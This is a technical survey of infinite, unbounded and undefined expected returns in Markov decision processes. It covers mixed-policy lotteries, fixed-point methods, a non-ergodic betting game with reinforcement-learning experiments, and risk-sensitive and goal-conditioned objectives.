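Each pure policy has a finite return, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. By Lemma 2 of Main and Randour, the return from a given starting state has a finite expectation under every policy exactly when a single number bounds the mean absolute return of every pure policy. This bound also covers randomised policies, because the mean absolute return of a mixed policy is an average over the pure policies it draws from. Without such a bound, the agent can mix pure policies with ever larger mean absolute returns into a St. Petersburg lottery, as it does here with its waiting times.

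The return can be unbounded without allowing such a lottery. Suppose we change the process so that each waiting step carries a 1% risk of ending it with a return of 0. Waiting r steps and then stopping now has a mean return of r × 0.99ʳ, which is largest at r = 99 and r = 100, at about 36.6. A lucky agent can still collect any total, but no policy, randomised or not, has a mean return above this maximum.

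Suppose the expected return is defined under every policy but may be infinite. Then, by Lemma 3, for each starting state the expected returns under all policies share a finite lower bound or a finite upper bound. If they had neither, then by Lemma 2 the positive part of the return would have an infinite mean under one policy, and the negative part would have an infinite mean under another. Choosing between these two policies by a coin toss would make the expected return undefined, contradicting the assumption.

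Because of the common bound, adding a suitable constant to the return makes all the expectations from a given state non-negative, or all of them non-positive. The expectation of a mixed policy is therefore still the average of the expectations of its pure policies, even when it is infinite, and averaging expected payoff vectors never requires subtracting infinity from infinity.

### Approximation by finite mixtures

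In the wait-then-stop process, the pure policies have returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. The convex hull of these returns contains every finite non-negative number but not infinity, so no finite mix of the policies matches the lottery's infinite expected return. Finite mixes can still have expected returns above any given finite number, and Theorem 14 generalises this.

Suppose every return has a defined expectation under every policy. Choose any policy, any error ε > 0 and any bound M. Some mix of finitely many pure policies then has an expected payoff vector with these properties:

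- Wherever the chosen policy's expectation is finite, the mix is within ε of it.
- Wherever it is plus infinity, the mix has at least M.
- Wherever it is minus infinity, the mix has at most −M.

The closure of a set is the set together with its limit points. The set of expected payoff vectors of all policies has the same closure as the convex hull of the expected payoff vectors of pure policies.

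In the variant with two returns, the agent can approximate the lottery's vector (1, ∞) in different ways. If it waits M steps and then stops, it gets (1, M), so it is certain to stop but its total is finite. If it stops at once with probability 0.999 and otherwise waits forever, it gets (0.999, ∞), so its expected total is infinite but one run in a thousand never ends. Both are good approximations under the theorem, but an operator who needs the agent to stop would reject the second.

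The proof turns an average over possibly uncountably many pure policies into a finite one:

1. *Write the policy as a mixed policy.* By Lemma 1, its expected payoff vector is the average of the vectors of the pure policies it draws from. This may require shifting the returns by a constant first, which Lemma 3 makes possible.

2. *Round the vectors.* Round every entry of every pure policy's vector to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, with k large enough that this is at most ε/3. There are only countably many possible rounded vectors, so the average becomes an infinite weighted sum, with one pure policy to represent each rounded vector. Rounding changes the finite entries of the average by at most ε/3.

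3. *Cut off the sum.* Keep the first n terms and give the leftover probability to the first policy on the list. The leftover shrinks to zero as n grows. For large enough n, the finite entries are therefore off by at most another ε/3, and the infinite ones have grown beyond M + ε in absolute value.

4. *Undo the rounding.* Replace the rounded vectors with the policies' true vectors. This adds an error of at most ε/3, for a total of at most ε.

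These steps assume that the pure policies in the mix have finite expectations. If the mix gives positive probability to pure policies with an infinite entry, we first approximate the other entries, then add one of those policies with a tiny probability. Any positive probability makes that entry infinite, and a small enough one barely changes the others.

For the lottery, cutting off the sum after 20 terms gives a mean just above 10 and waiting times of up to 524,288 steps. A pure policy that waits 11 steps has a higher mean, so the mix from the proof can be much more complicated than necessary.

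An approximation is often enough to meet a finite target exactly. If some policy beats the target by at least ε on every return, a finite mix that comes within ε/2 of that policy still beats the target. By Corollary 17, mixing at most d pure policies is enough when there are d returns. The only finite targets this doesn't cover are those on the boundary, where no policy has such a margin.

### Limit points that no policy attains

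Two sets can have the same closure even if neither contains a particular limit point. In Example 24 of Main and Randour, the agent can stay or leave permanently. The first return is the discounted sum of a reward of 1 per step from the moment the agent leaves, with a discount factor of 1/2. The second return is the number of steps until the agent has left, and is infinite if it never leaves.

Leaving at once gives the payoff vector (2, 1), staying for k steps and then leaving gives (2/2ᵏ, k + 1), and staying forever gives (0, ∞). If the agent leaves at once with probability 0.999 and otherwise stays forever, its expected payoff vector is (1.998, ∞). It can get arbitrarily close to (2, ∞) by raising the probability of leaving at once towards 1.

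However, no policy attains (2, ∞). The first return is 2 if the agent leaves at once and lower otherwise, so a mean of 2 requires leaving at once with probability 1, and then the second return is 1. In the wait-then-stop process, the convex hull of the pure policies' expected returns excludes infinity, but the lottery attains it. In Example 24, even randomising over infinitely many policies does not attain (2, ∞).

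### Policies that converge while their expectations do not

The closure theorem compares sets of expectations, so it doesn't show how the expectation changes as a policy changes gradually. A sequence of policies converges to a limit policy if, after every history, the action probabilities approach those of the limit policy. For pure policies, this means that after each history, the policies in the sequence eventually choose the same action as the limit policy.

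In the process with the actions "try" and "wait" (Example 23), the policies that give up after n attempts all have infinite expected cost, but they converge to "always try", whose expected cost is 2. This jump can't be seen from the set of expected costs, which is closed because it consists of every number from 2 upwards, together with infinity.

In the wait-then-stop process, each extra step of waiting before stopping raises the expected return, but waiting forever has a return of 0. An agent that improved its policy by repeatedly adding one more step would therefore approach waiting forever, the worst policy.

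The causes differ between the two processes. In the wait-then-stop process, the return is discontinuous. Two runs can agree for a million steps, after which one stops with a return of a million and the other continues forever with a return of 0. In the try-or-wait process, the cost is continuous even where it is infinite, because a run that never finishes has infinite cost and any run that agrees with it for 1,000 steps has a cost of at least 1,000. So the expected return can vary discontinuously with the policy even when the return is continuous.

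### When the set is closed

Theorem 22 guarantees a closed set in finite processes with continuous returns if the squares of those returns are universally integrable. The proof needs this condition because it caps the return at a large number M.

The capped return is bounded and continuous, so the first few steps of a run determine it almost completely. Policies that converge eventually assign nearly the same probabilities to those first few steps, so their expected capped returns converge too. It remains to show that capping makes little difference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, capping a non-negative return R at M lowers its mean by at most

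√(E[R²] × P(R ≥ M)).

Lemma 2, applied to R², bounds E[R²] by the same constant for all policies. The probability that R exceeds M also goes to zero uniformly across policies as M grows, so a single cap works for all of them. The expected return is therefore continuous in the policy. In a finite process, every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. If the vectors of the original sequence approach a limit, the policy that the subsequence converges to attains that limit.

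The try-or-wait process lacks this guarantee. If each run's cost is capped at 1,000, the policy of giving up after 20 attempts has a mean cost of about 2.001, close to the 2 for always trying. Without the cap, the mean cost of giving up after 20 attempts is infinite, so no finite cap approximates it well.

Main and Randour leave open whether universal integrability of the returns themselves would be enough. A common bound on the means does not guarantee that a single cap works for every policy. Suppose the nth policy in a family has a return of n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Every policy then has a mean of 1, but under any fixed cap, the mean of the nth policy approaches 0 as n grows. The condition on squares excludes this family because the mean squared return of the nth policy is n, which grows without bound.

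The open case is narrow. In a finite process, a continuous return that is finite on every run is bounded, so it satisfies the condition on squares. Shortest-path costs that are continuous and universally integrable also satisfy it. A counterexample would have to be a return that is not a shortest-path cost and is infinite on some runs, but has a finite mean under every policy.

### Non-negative totals as least fixed points

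If rewards are never negative, their expected total always exists, but an equation for it can have more than one solution. For example, the expected total x of always trying satisfies x = 1 + x/2, which both 2 and infinity solve. Batz and colleagues prove that the expected total is the smallest solution, even in processes where rewards and expected totals can be infinite.

Their processes have countably many states, finitely many actions and finitely many possible next states after each action. Let v assign a value between 0 and infinity to each state. The Bellman operator Φ produces new values by looking one step ahead:

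(Φv)(s) = reward(s) + max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′).

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. For costs, a minimum replaces the maximum. A fixed point is a v that Φ leaves unchanged. The v that assigns infinity to every state is always a fixed point, so an infinite solution doesn't prove that the expected total is infinite. The least fixed point gives the supremum of the expected totals over all pure policies or, for costs, their minimum.

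To see why, start with v = 0 and apply Φ repeatedly. After n applications, the values are the best expected totals over n rewards. They never decrease, because rewards are non-negative. Every fixed point w satisfies 0 ≤ w, so applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(0) ≤ Φ(w) = w, and repeating this step shows that the values never exceed w. Their limit is therefore the least fixed point. For the lowest mean cost in the try-or-wait process, the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, ... approach 2. For the highest mean cost, the values 1, 2, 3, ... grow to infinity because the agent can wait forever.

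The same method shows that the random walk with an exit takes an infinite mean number of steps to reach it. Let v(n) be the mean number of steps to the exit from a point n steps away. Then v(0) = 0 and v(n) = 1 + (v(n − 1) + v(n + 1))/2 for n > 0. The finite solutions have the form v(n) = cn − n² for a constant c. They all become negative once n exceeds c, which is impossible for a number of steps, so v(n) must be infinite for every n > 0.

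The least fixed point gives the best value, but sometimes no policy attains it. For costs, Batz and colleagues prove that some deterministic memoryless policy always attains the minimum. For rewards, they give an example, closely related to the wait-then-stop process, in which the supremum is infinite but every deterministic policy has a finite expected total. They consider only deterministic policies, which rules out the lottery.

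In another of their examples, the environment provides the randomness. The stages are numbered from 0, and at stage i the agent can move on safely or gamble. Half the time the gamble ends the process with a reward of i + 1, and otherwise the agent moves on. Gambling at every stage has a mean reward of 2. Gambling only at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a mean of 2/2 + 3/4 + 5/8 + 9/16 + …, which is infinite because every term exceeds 1/2. This policy is deterministic, so an agent can create a St. Petersburg lottery even if it is forbidden to randomise.

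Least fixed points can also be used to prove that an expected total is finite without calculating it. If applying Φ to some v doesn't raise any of its values, then v is at least as large as the least fixed point, a principle known as Park induction. Take the wait-then-stop process with a 1% risk per step, and let v(i) = i + 99 be a candidate bound on the value of having collected i so far. Stopping gives i, and waiting gives 0.99 × v(i + 1) = 0.99 × (i + 100) = 0.99i + 99. Neither exceeds i + 99, so no pure policy can average more than v(0) = 99 from the start. The true maximum is 36.6, but any finite bound on the pure policies is enough for Lemma 2, so the expected return is finite under every randomised policy too.

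## A repeated bet whose average grows while most players lose

In the wait-then-stop process, agents reached an infinite expected return by drawing ever longer waiting times. A player can also reach one by repeating the same bet. The player starts with 100 dollars and bets all their wealth on a fair coin flip each round. Heads raises that wealth by 50%, and tails lowers it by 40%.

On average, a round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the mean after n rounds is 100 × 1.05ⁿ. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. The share of heads approaches one half in almost every run, so wealth tends to zero with probability 1 even though its mean grows without limit.

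After 100 rounds, the mean is about $13,150 and the median is about $0.52. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and only 14% get that many. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 runs. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

### Discounting against growth

Now treat wealth as the reward at each step, beginning with the initial 100 dollars. With discount factor γ, the expected discounted return is

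100 × (1 + 1.05γ + (1.05γ)² + …).

The discounted sum is finite only if γ is below 1/1.05, about 0.952. If γ is 0.95, each term is 0.9975 times the one before and the sum is 100/0.0025 = 40,000. Raising γ to 0.99 makes that ratio 1.0395, so the sum is infinite.

Almost every run still has a finite return when γ is 0.99, because its discounted rewards shrink in the long run by a factor of about 0.99 × 0.949 = 0.939 per round. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the mean return infinite, but it only raises the return of a run that shrinks steadily at the typical rate from about 1,013 to 1,645. Even the finite mean of 40,000 at γ = 0.95 would be hard to estimate by simulation, because the mean square of the discounted reward grows by a factor of about 1.18 per round, which gives the return infinite variance.

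Feinberg and Piunovskiy use a standard condition, the weighted-norm condition, to handle unbounded rewards of this kind. It requires a positive function w of the state, called a weight, such that:

- the size of the reward is at most a constant C times the weight of the current state, whatever the action;
- the mean weight of the starting state is finite;
- for some number b below 1, the discount factor times the expected next weight is at most b times the current weight, for every state and action.

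Rewards may therefore grow without limit as long as discounting shrinks the weight faster than it is expected to grow. After t steps, the expected discounted weight is at most bᵗ times its starting value w₀, so the mean absolute return is at most C × w₀/(1 − b). This bound holds for every policy, so the return is universally integrable and the convex hull theorem applies.

In the coin game, wealth can serve as the weight. With γ = 0.95, b is 0.9975 and the bound is 40,000, which is exactly the mean return of a player who always stakes everything. With γ = 0.99 the condition fails, and no other weight can satisfy it because that player's mean return is infinite.

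Feinberg and Piunovskiy apply the condition by converting the process into one with bounded rewards. They divide each reward by the weight and scale each next state's probability in proportion to its weight. For the coin game with γ = 0.95, the conversion gives a constant reward of 100 per round, a discount factor of 0.9975, and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75/1.05 = 5/7. The expected return is still 40,000, but a typical run now has about 71% heads, which means that the original game's mean comes mostly from players who get about that share of heads.

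A reward that grows more slowly than wealth needs less discounting. Suppose the reward is the square root of wealth and the player may stake any fraction each round. The expected square root grows by a factor of at most 1.0062 per round, so a discount factor of 0.99 is enough. If the reward is the logarithm of wealth, any discount factor below 1 is enough, because a round changes the logarithm by at most about 0.51 however rich the player is.

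### How much to stake

If the player stakes a fraction F of their wealth each round, mean wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per round. Typical wealth grows by a factor of √((1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F)), or √(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²). This factor is largest at F = 0.25 and falls below 1 when F exceeds 0.5. The Kelly criterion chooses the stake with the highest typical growth.

| Stake | Mean growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Expected discounted return, γ = 0.95 | Expected discounted return, γ = 0.99 |
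|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 1.0060 | 182 | 2,469 | 1,000,000 |
| 25% | 1.0125 | 1.0062 | 186 | 2,623 | infinite |
| 50% | 1.025 | 1 | 100 | 3,810 | infinite |
| 100% | 1.05 | 0.949 | 0.52 | 40,000 | infinite |

With γ = 0.95, the mean return is highest when the player stakes everything. With γ = 0.99, it is infinite for every constant stake above about 20.2%. It is therefore the same for a player who stakes a quarter and almost surely grows rich as for one who stakes everything and almost surely loses it.

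### What trained agents did

A reward process is called ergodic if the average over many runs at one moment equals the average over time along a single run. The coin game is not ergodic. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn to make bets that raise the average but lose in most runs. This was plausible but not certain, because such algorithms only estimate the mean from samples and might never see the rare runs that dominate it.

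They trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and let it choose its stake each round. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times, for 1,000 rounds each. They then repeated the training with transformed rewards.

| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
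| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The agent trained on raw wealth was ruined in most of its runs and also had the lowest sample mean, although it was trained to maximise the mean. Baumann and colleagues explain that it had a few enormous wins during training and learned to value risky stakes, while 100 test runs were too few to contain such a win. Over a million test runs, its mean rose to about 48,010, which is probably still far below the true mean. A constant stake of about 69% would produce the observed median, and the true mean for that stake after 1,000 rounds would be around 4 × 10¹⁶.

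The agent trained on logarithms did well but staked too little. Its median and mean both match a constant stake of about 10%, whereas the optimal stake of 25% would give a median near 50,000.

In most problems nobody knows the right transformation in advance, so Baumann and colleagues estimate it from data. They record a run and fit a smooth curve v(x) to the squared change in the return when its current value is x. They then give the transformation h a slope of 1/√v(x), so that steps in h(x) are about the same size everywhere. In the coin game with everything staked, the typical step is about 0.45 times current wealth, so the slope of h is proportional to 1/x and h is a multiple of the logarithm.

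The learned transformation may have beaten the logarithm by luck, since results vary between training runs. Agents trained on transformed rewards also sometimes got stuck at never betting. Baumann and colleagues also tried the transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the length of a pole or a robot arm between training and testing. It helped slightly with the pole and greatly with the arm. Those tests used five runs each and concern robustness to a changed environment, not infinite means.

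### Where averages over runs and over time part

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two averages agree in the long run if the policy produces a process with finitely many states that eventually stays in one group of states and keeps revisiting all of them without a fixed cycle. Wealth in the coin game never settles in this way, and its two averages differ. They also differ when the agent can have an accident from which it can't recover.

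The paper's example of an accident is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk per trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points on the next trip, against 80 for the safe one, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

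The robot's problem is easier to fix than the gambler's. The expected total from always taking the direct route never exceeds 99 × 90 = 8,910 points, and the safe route has the higher expected total from 23 trips onwards, so comparing means over a long enough horizon gives the right answer. But in the coin game, staking everything has the highest mean at every horizon. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises the long-run average reward, does not help there because it takes the expectation before letting time go to infinity.

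The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues describes two alternatives to learning a transformation. One adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective. It finds a winning policy in the coin game, but so far it works only with a finite list of actions and requires tuning two extra settings. The other makes the agent face the same bet many times within a training episode. Longer episodes don't change which stake has the highest mean, but according to the tutorial, they make enormous wins so rare that the average an agent observes moves towards the typical outcome. The agent thus learns a better policy because its sample misses the runs that dominate the true mean. Researchers have tried all three methods only in fairly simple environments, and how discounting fits in remains an open question.

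### Is this just logarithmic utility?

One can object that the transformed agent still maximises an expectation. Its rewards add up to the total change in log wealth, so it maximises expected logarithmic utility, which economists have long used to describe people who dislike risk. On this view, mean wealth is a valid objective, and a risk-neutral owner who pools many runs should still prefer it.

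Baumann and colleagues reply that the logarithm comes from the dynamics of the game and needs no assumption about psychology, so it makes sense for machines too. Their approach can also lead to different choices from logarithmic utility. Suppose the player wins 50 dollars or loses 40 each round, whatever their wealth. Because these amounts don't depend on wealth, no transformation is needed and the player should accept every round, at least while there is no danger of going broke. A player with logarithmic utility accepts one such bet only if their wealth w is above 200 dollars, because only then does (w + 50)(w − 40) exceed w².

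In the original game, the growth argument also holds without a utility function. In the long run, a player who always stakes 25% almost surely ends up ahead of a player who stakes any other fixed percentage, and the ratio of their wealth grows without limit. But this doesn't determine what an owner with few rounds to play should want.

The effect of pooling depends on when it happens. If many players bet everything for 100 rounds and share their wealth only at the end, the group needs far more than 62,000 members to have a good chance of getting close to the mean. For 1,000 rounds, it would need more than 10⁴⁰. If they share equally after every round, three players with separate coins are enough for the group's typical wealth to grow by about 1.6% per round, and a large group gets close to the full 5%. The mean is therefore a sound guide for an owner who can move money between runs in progress,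 but for one who can only add up the results afterwards, it becomes a poor guide as the runs get longer.

### Objectives that dynamic programming can optimise

If the mean is the wrong objective, the choice of a replacement is limited by what an agent can compute. The usual method is dynamic programming. It starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards, treating the later choices as settled. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which summaries of the return this method can optimise exactly in every process with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their answer is the generalised means

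(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)],

where R is the return. A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse, a positive λ makes it risk-seeking, and the ordinary mean is the limit as λ approaches 0. The result covers every summary that changes continuously with the distribution of returns, in the sense of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

The proof uses two properties that working backwards requires. The independence property says that if one distribution of returns is better than another, mixing both with the same third distribution must not reverse the order, because the best action in one state should not depend on what would have happened in another. The translation property says that adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse the order, because the agent chooses without knowing how much it has already collected.

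Ranking gambles by their median violates the independence axiom. Suppose an agent can choose between 1 for certain and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The medians are 1 and 0, so it takes the certain 1. Now suppose the agent has only an even chance of facing this choice and otherwise gets 10. If it plans to take the certain 1, its median outcome across runs is 1. If it plans to gamble, it gets 10 in 70% of runs and the median is 10, so it now prefers the gamble.

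Logarithmic utility has the independence property but not the translation property, since a player using it should decline the flat bet with 100 dollars but accept it with 300. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a continuous summary with the independence property ranks distributions by the expectation of some utility function f. Translation then requires f(x + c) = a(c)f(x) + b(c) for every shift c, with a(c) positive. Differentiating gives f′(x + c) = a(c)f′(x), so the slope of f is constant or exponential. A constant slope gives the mean, and an exponential slope gives the other generalised means.

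None of these suits the coin game. A player who maximizes the mean stakes everything. In a single round, a player who maximizes a risk-averse exponential utility stakes about 0.25/|λ| dollars regardless of wealth, as long as the player has that much. When Baumann and colleagues trained agents with exponential transformations, the risk-averse agents learned never to bet, and the risk-seeking ones produced numbers too large for the computer.

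Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole distribution of the return in each state, but Marthe and colleagues prove that this does not add to the list. The method can still evaluate a given policy approximately. If the algorithm stores N equally likely values per distribution, its error for the CVaR of the worst share α after H steps is at most H²Δ/(2Nα), where Δ is the width of the range of a single reward. For unbounded rewards, Δ is infinite, so the bound gives no limit on the error.

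### Adding past rewards to the state

The translation property matters only because the agent's state doesn't record the rewards collected so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds this information to the state as a quantity called the stock. The stock is a chosen starting value plus the running total of rewards, and with discounting it is also divided by γ at every step. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the idea in 2011 for CVaR. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, dynamic programming on the enlarged state can optimise any expected utility.

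In the coin game, the stock is the player's wealth. Ávila Pires and colleagues also show how to turn a utility f into ordinary rewards. Without discounting, the reward for a step is f(new stock) − f(old stock). When f is the logarithm, this is the reward that produced the winning policies above.

CVaR is not an expected utility, but a search over starting stocks reduces it to one. CVaR is the largest value of g − s/α over all targets g, where s is the expected shortfall below g and α is the chosen share of worst cases. For each g, the agent only has to minimise s, which is equivalent to maximising an expected utility. After two rounds with everything staked, wealth is 36, 90 or 225 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the worst half averages 63. With g = 90, the expected shortfall is 54/4 = 13.5, and the formula gives the same value, 90 − 13.5/0.5 = 63.

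| Objective | Original state, fixed number of steps | With stock, fixed number of steps | With stock, discounted and endless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a target | no | yes | can fail |
| CVaR | no | yes, with a search | approximately, with a search |

The first two columns assume no discounting. With discounting, multiplying every outcome by the factor γ must not change the order of preference, which rules out exponential utility. For endless processes, the guarantee also requires that f never change faster than some fixed rate.

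Otherwise, an agent can put off a reward forever. For example, an agent might want to maximise the probability of a positive return, and at each step it can either wait for no reward or take a reward of 1 and finish. The discounted reward stays positive however long the agent waits, so waiting one more step always looks optimal. An agent that follows this reasoning at every step never takes the reward. The wait-then-stop process had the same problem, but here the objective is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1.

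Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network agent on these principles. In a small grid world, they trained it to produce a target return specified by its starting stock. For targets of 7, 5 and 3, it averaged 6.95, 4.98 and 3.00. In another grid, a safe exit gave a reward of 1, and a risky exit gave 3 but lay behind cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The same trained agent chose the safe exit when they set it to maximise the CVaR of a small share of worst cases, and chose the risky exit more often as that share grew. It sometimes collected nothing, because errors in its estimates made every action look equally good and it moved at random.

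Marthe and colleagues note that including the running total in the state adds a continuous dimension, which requires much more computation. The theory of Ávila Pires and colleagues also assumes a common bound on the mean size of the reward in every state. Such a bound exists for n rounds of the coin game, because wealth cannot exceed 100 × 1.5ⁿ. In endless play, wealth has no upper limit, so the mean size of the next win or loss is also unbounded and the guarantees no longer apply.

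## Unlimited gains and losses, where the expectation is undefined

In the repeated bet, a player could lose no more than their wealth, so the expected return was always defined, though sometimes infinite. If a process allows both unlimited gains and unlimited losses, the expectation may be undefined.

Suppose a process moves with equal probability to one of two states and stays there forever, receiving a reward of +1 per step in the first and −1 per step in the second. After n rewards the total is n or −n with equal probability, so its mean is 0. The expected discounted total is also 0 for every discount factor below 1. But the undiscounted infinite total is +∞ or −∞, each with probability 1/2, so its expectation is undefined.

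### Finite horizons and the infinite total

The finite-horizon means of this process converge to 0, but using that limit as its value changes the criterion for comparing policies. Ranking policies by the limit of their finite-horizon means can conflict with ranking them by the mean of the infinite total, even when both exist.

Suppose an agent can play a fair game that pays +1 or −1 per round, and it stops as soon as it is 1 ahead. A fair random walk reaches +1 with probability 1, so the final total is 1 on almost every run. But each round has mean 0, so the mean total is 0 at every finite horizon. After 100 rounds, about 8% of agents are still playing, and they are down by 11.6 on average, which cancels the gains of the other 92%. As the horizon grows, fewer agents are still playing, but their average loss grows enough to keep the mean at 0.

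| Policy | Mean total after n payments | Mean of the infinite total |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for ever or −1 for ever, with equal probability | 0 | undefined |
| The same, with probability 0.6 for +1 | 0.2n | undefined |
| Take 1/2 and stop | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Play the fair game until 1 ahead | 0 | 1 |

Taking 1/2 ranks above the fair game at every finite horizon but below it on the infinite total. The finite-horizon ranking suits an owner who may have to settle the account at some fixed late date, while the infinite total suits one who can let every run finish, however much debt it builds up. The 0.6 coin also ranks above the even one at finite horizons, but the infinite total does not rank either coin above the other.

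### Counting the total at a goal

Many processes have a goal state where a run ends, such as a program halting. Often the total is infinite because the run never reaches the goal, so there are three possible fixes. The first restricts the agent to policies that reach the goal with probability 1. The second allows any policy but counts the total as 0 for runs that miss the goal. The mean of this modified total is called the partial expectation. The third averages only over the runs that reach the goal, which gives the conditional expectation.

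*Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (Piribauer and Baier, 2019) gives a process in which the three repairs lead to different choices. The agent can either stop, which takes it to the goal, or play a round that adds 1 to its total with probability 1/2 and subtracts 2 otherwise. It loses 1/2 per round on average, so if it never stops, its total falls to minus infinity.

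Let p be the probability that the agent ever gets 1 ahead. Half the time, it does so in the first round. Otherwise it is 2 behind and has to climb three levels, each with probability p. So p = 1/2 + p³/2. Since the agent loses on average, p is less than 1, which leaves the solution p = 1/Φ, about 0.618, where Φ = (1 + √5)/2 is the golden ratio. The probability of ever getting k ahead is 1/Φᵏ.

| Policy | Chance of reaching the goal | Partial expectation | Conditional expectation |
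|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop when 1 ahead | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1 |
| Stop when 2 ahead | 0.382 | 0.764 | 2 |
| Stop when 3 ahead | 0.236 | 0.708 | 3 |
| Stop when 10 ahead | 0.008 | 0.081 | 10 |

Among policies that are certain to reach the goal, stopping immediately is best, with a mean of 0. The partial expectation is highest, at 2/Φ² = 3 − √5, when the agent waits until it is 2 ahead before stopping. This value is irrational even though every probability and reward in the process is rational. With non-negative rewards, the optimal partial and conditional expectations are always rational if they are finite.

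The conditional expectation has no maximum here, because a more distant target always raises it. An agent that waits until it is 10 ahead fails more than 99% of the time and still scores higher than one that stops at 3. If half of all runs go straight to the goal with a total of 0 before the game begins, these runs stay in the average, and the score for a target of k becomes k/(Φᵏ + 1), which has a maximum of about 0.573 at k = 3.

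The partial expectation gives the agent a reason to reach the goal, but it counts losses as 0 in runs that never get there. The policy of waiting to be 2 ahead misses the goal in 62% of runs, and in those runs the debt grows without limit. Ignoring that debt is appropriate if gains and losses take effect only at the goal, but badly misleading if somebody has to pay the debt along the way. Conditioning makes sense when the question concerns a rare event, such as the mean cost of repairs in runs where a particular fault occurs.

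A policy's conditional expectation exceeds θ exactly when subtracting θ from the total of every successful run leaves its partial expectation positive. The +1 and −1 process has no goal, so no policy surely reaches one, the partial expectation is 0, and the conditional expectation would require dividing by zero.

### When the best value is finite

Requiring the agent to reach the goal doesn't guarantee a finite expectation. Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes*, state that every policy that surely reaches the goal has a finite expectation. This is true for policies with finite memory, but the St. Petersburg lottery in the wait-then-stop process stops with probability 1 and has an infinite mean. If the agent could also choose to lose 1 per step while waiting, it could toss a coin to decide whether its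 lottery pays a gain or a loss, and the expectation would be undefined.

The best value may be infinite even if every policy under consideration has a finite mean, as in the wait-then-stop process. In the fair game, an agent that stops only when it is K ahead has a mean final total of K, and K can be arbitrarily large.

Whether the best expectation is finite depends on end components, which are sets of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can remain forever while still being able to get from any state to any other. In a finite process with integer rewards, where the goal can be reached from every state, the best mean total among policies that surely reach the goal is finite exactly when no end component lets the agent push its running total above every bound with probability 1. The best partial expectation is finite under exactly the same condition. For the best conditional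 expectation to be finite, there must also be no policy that always misses the goal and can complete a cycle with a positive total. Always playing the losing game violates this requirement, because a single round can add 1 and return the agent to the same state.

Baier and colleagues check an end component by first computing its highest possible long-run average reward. The agent can drive its total reward to infinity if that average is positive, but not if it is negative. If the average is 0, they examine a policy that attains it. If the policy has a cycle with a positive total, the running total eventually swings above every bound, as in the fair game. If all the policy's cycles sum to 0, Baier and colleagues replace them with direct routes that have the same totals, then repeat the check on the simpler process. Each replacement removes at least one state-action pair, so the procedure ends,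 and its running time is polynomial in the size of the process.

When no component allows the total to climb this way, high totals are exponentially unlikely under every policy. In the losing game, the highest total the agent ever reaches is at least n with probability 1/Φⁿ, so the mean of that highest total is 1/Φ + 1/Φ² + 1/Φ³ + … = Φ, about 1.618. No stopping rule has a larger mean gain. The positive part of the final total therefore has a finite mean under every policy, so the expectation is always defined. It is minus infinity for a policy that never stops.

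### Finding the best policy

When rewards are non-negative, an agent maximising the partial expectation can stop tracking its total reward once that total is large enough, and from then on it should maximise its chance of reaching the goal. If rewards can also be negative, a large total can shrink again, so the agent may have to keep tracking it.

Piribauer and Baier describe a state in which the agent has two ways to try to reach the goal, each of which succeeds half the time. The first subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward and lets it try again after a failure, while the second subtracts nothing but allows no further attempt. An agent that arrives with a total of r, where r is at least 2, does best to try the first way up to r − 2 times before trying the second. From r = 3 upwards, a limit of r − 3 does equally well. Since r can be any number, no finite memory is enough. If the best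 partial or conditional expectation is finite, though, a deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the running total can attain it.

An algorithm can approximate these optimal values to within any ε in time exponential in the size of the process and polynomial in log(1/ε). Deciding whether an optimal value exceeds a given rational number is harder. Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, relate this decision to the Positivity problem. That problem concerns sequences like Fibonacci's, in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous k terms, and is to determine whether such a sequence ever becomes negative. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always do this, and one that worked even for k = 6 would be a major breakthrough in number theory.

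The 2024 paper encodes any such sequence in a process whose optimal value exceeds a threshold exactly when the sequence has a negative term. A general algorithm for the threshold question would therefore solve the Positivity problem, so the threshold question is called Positivity-hard.

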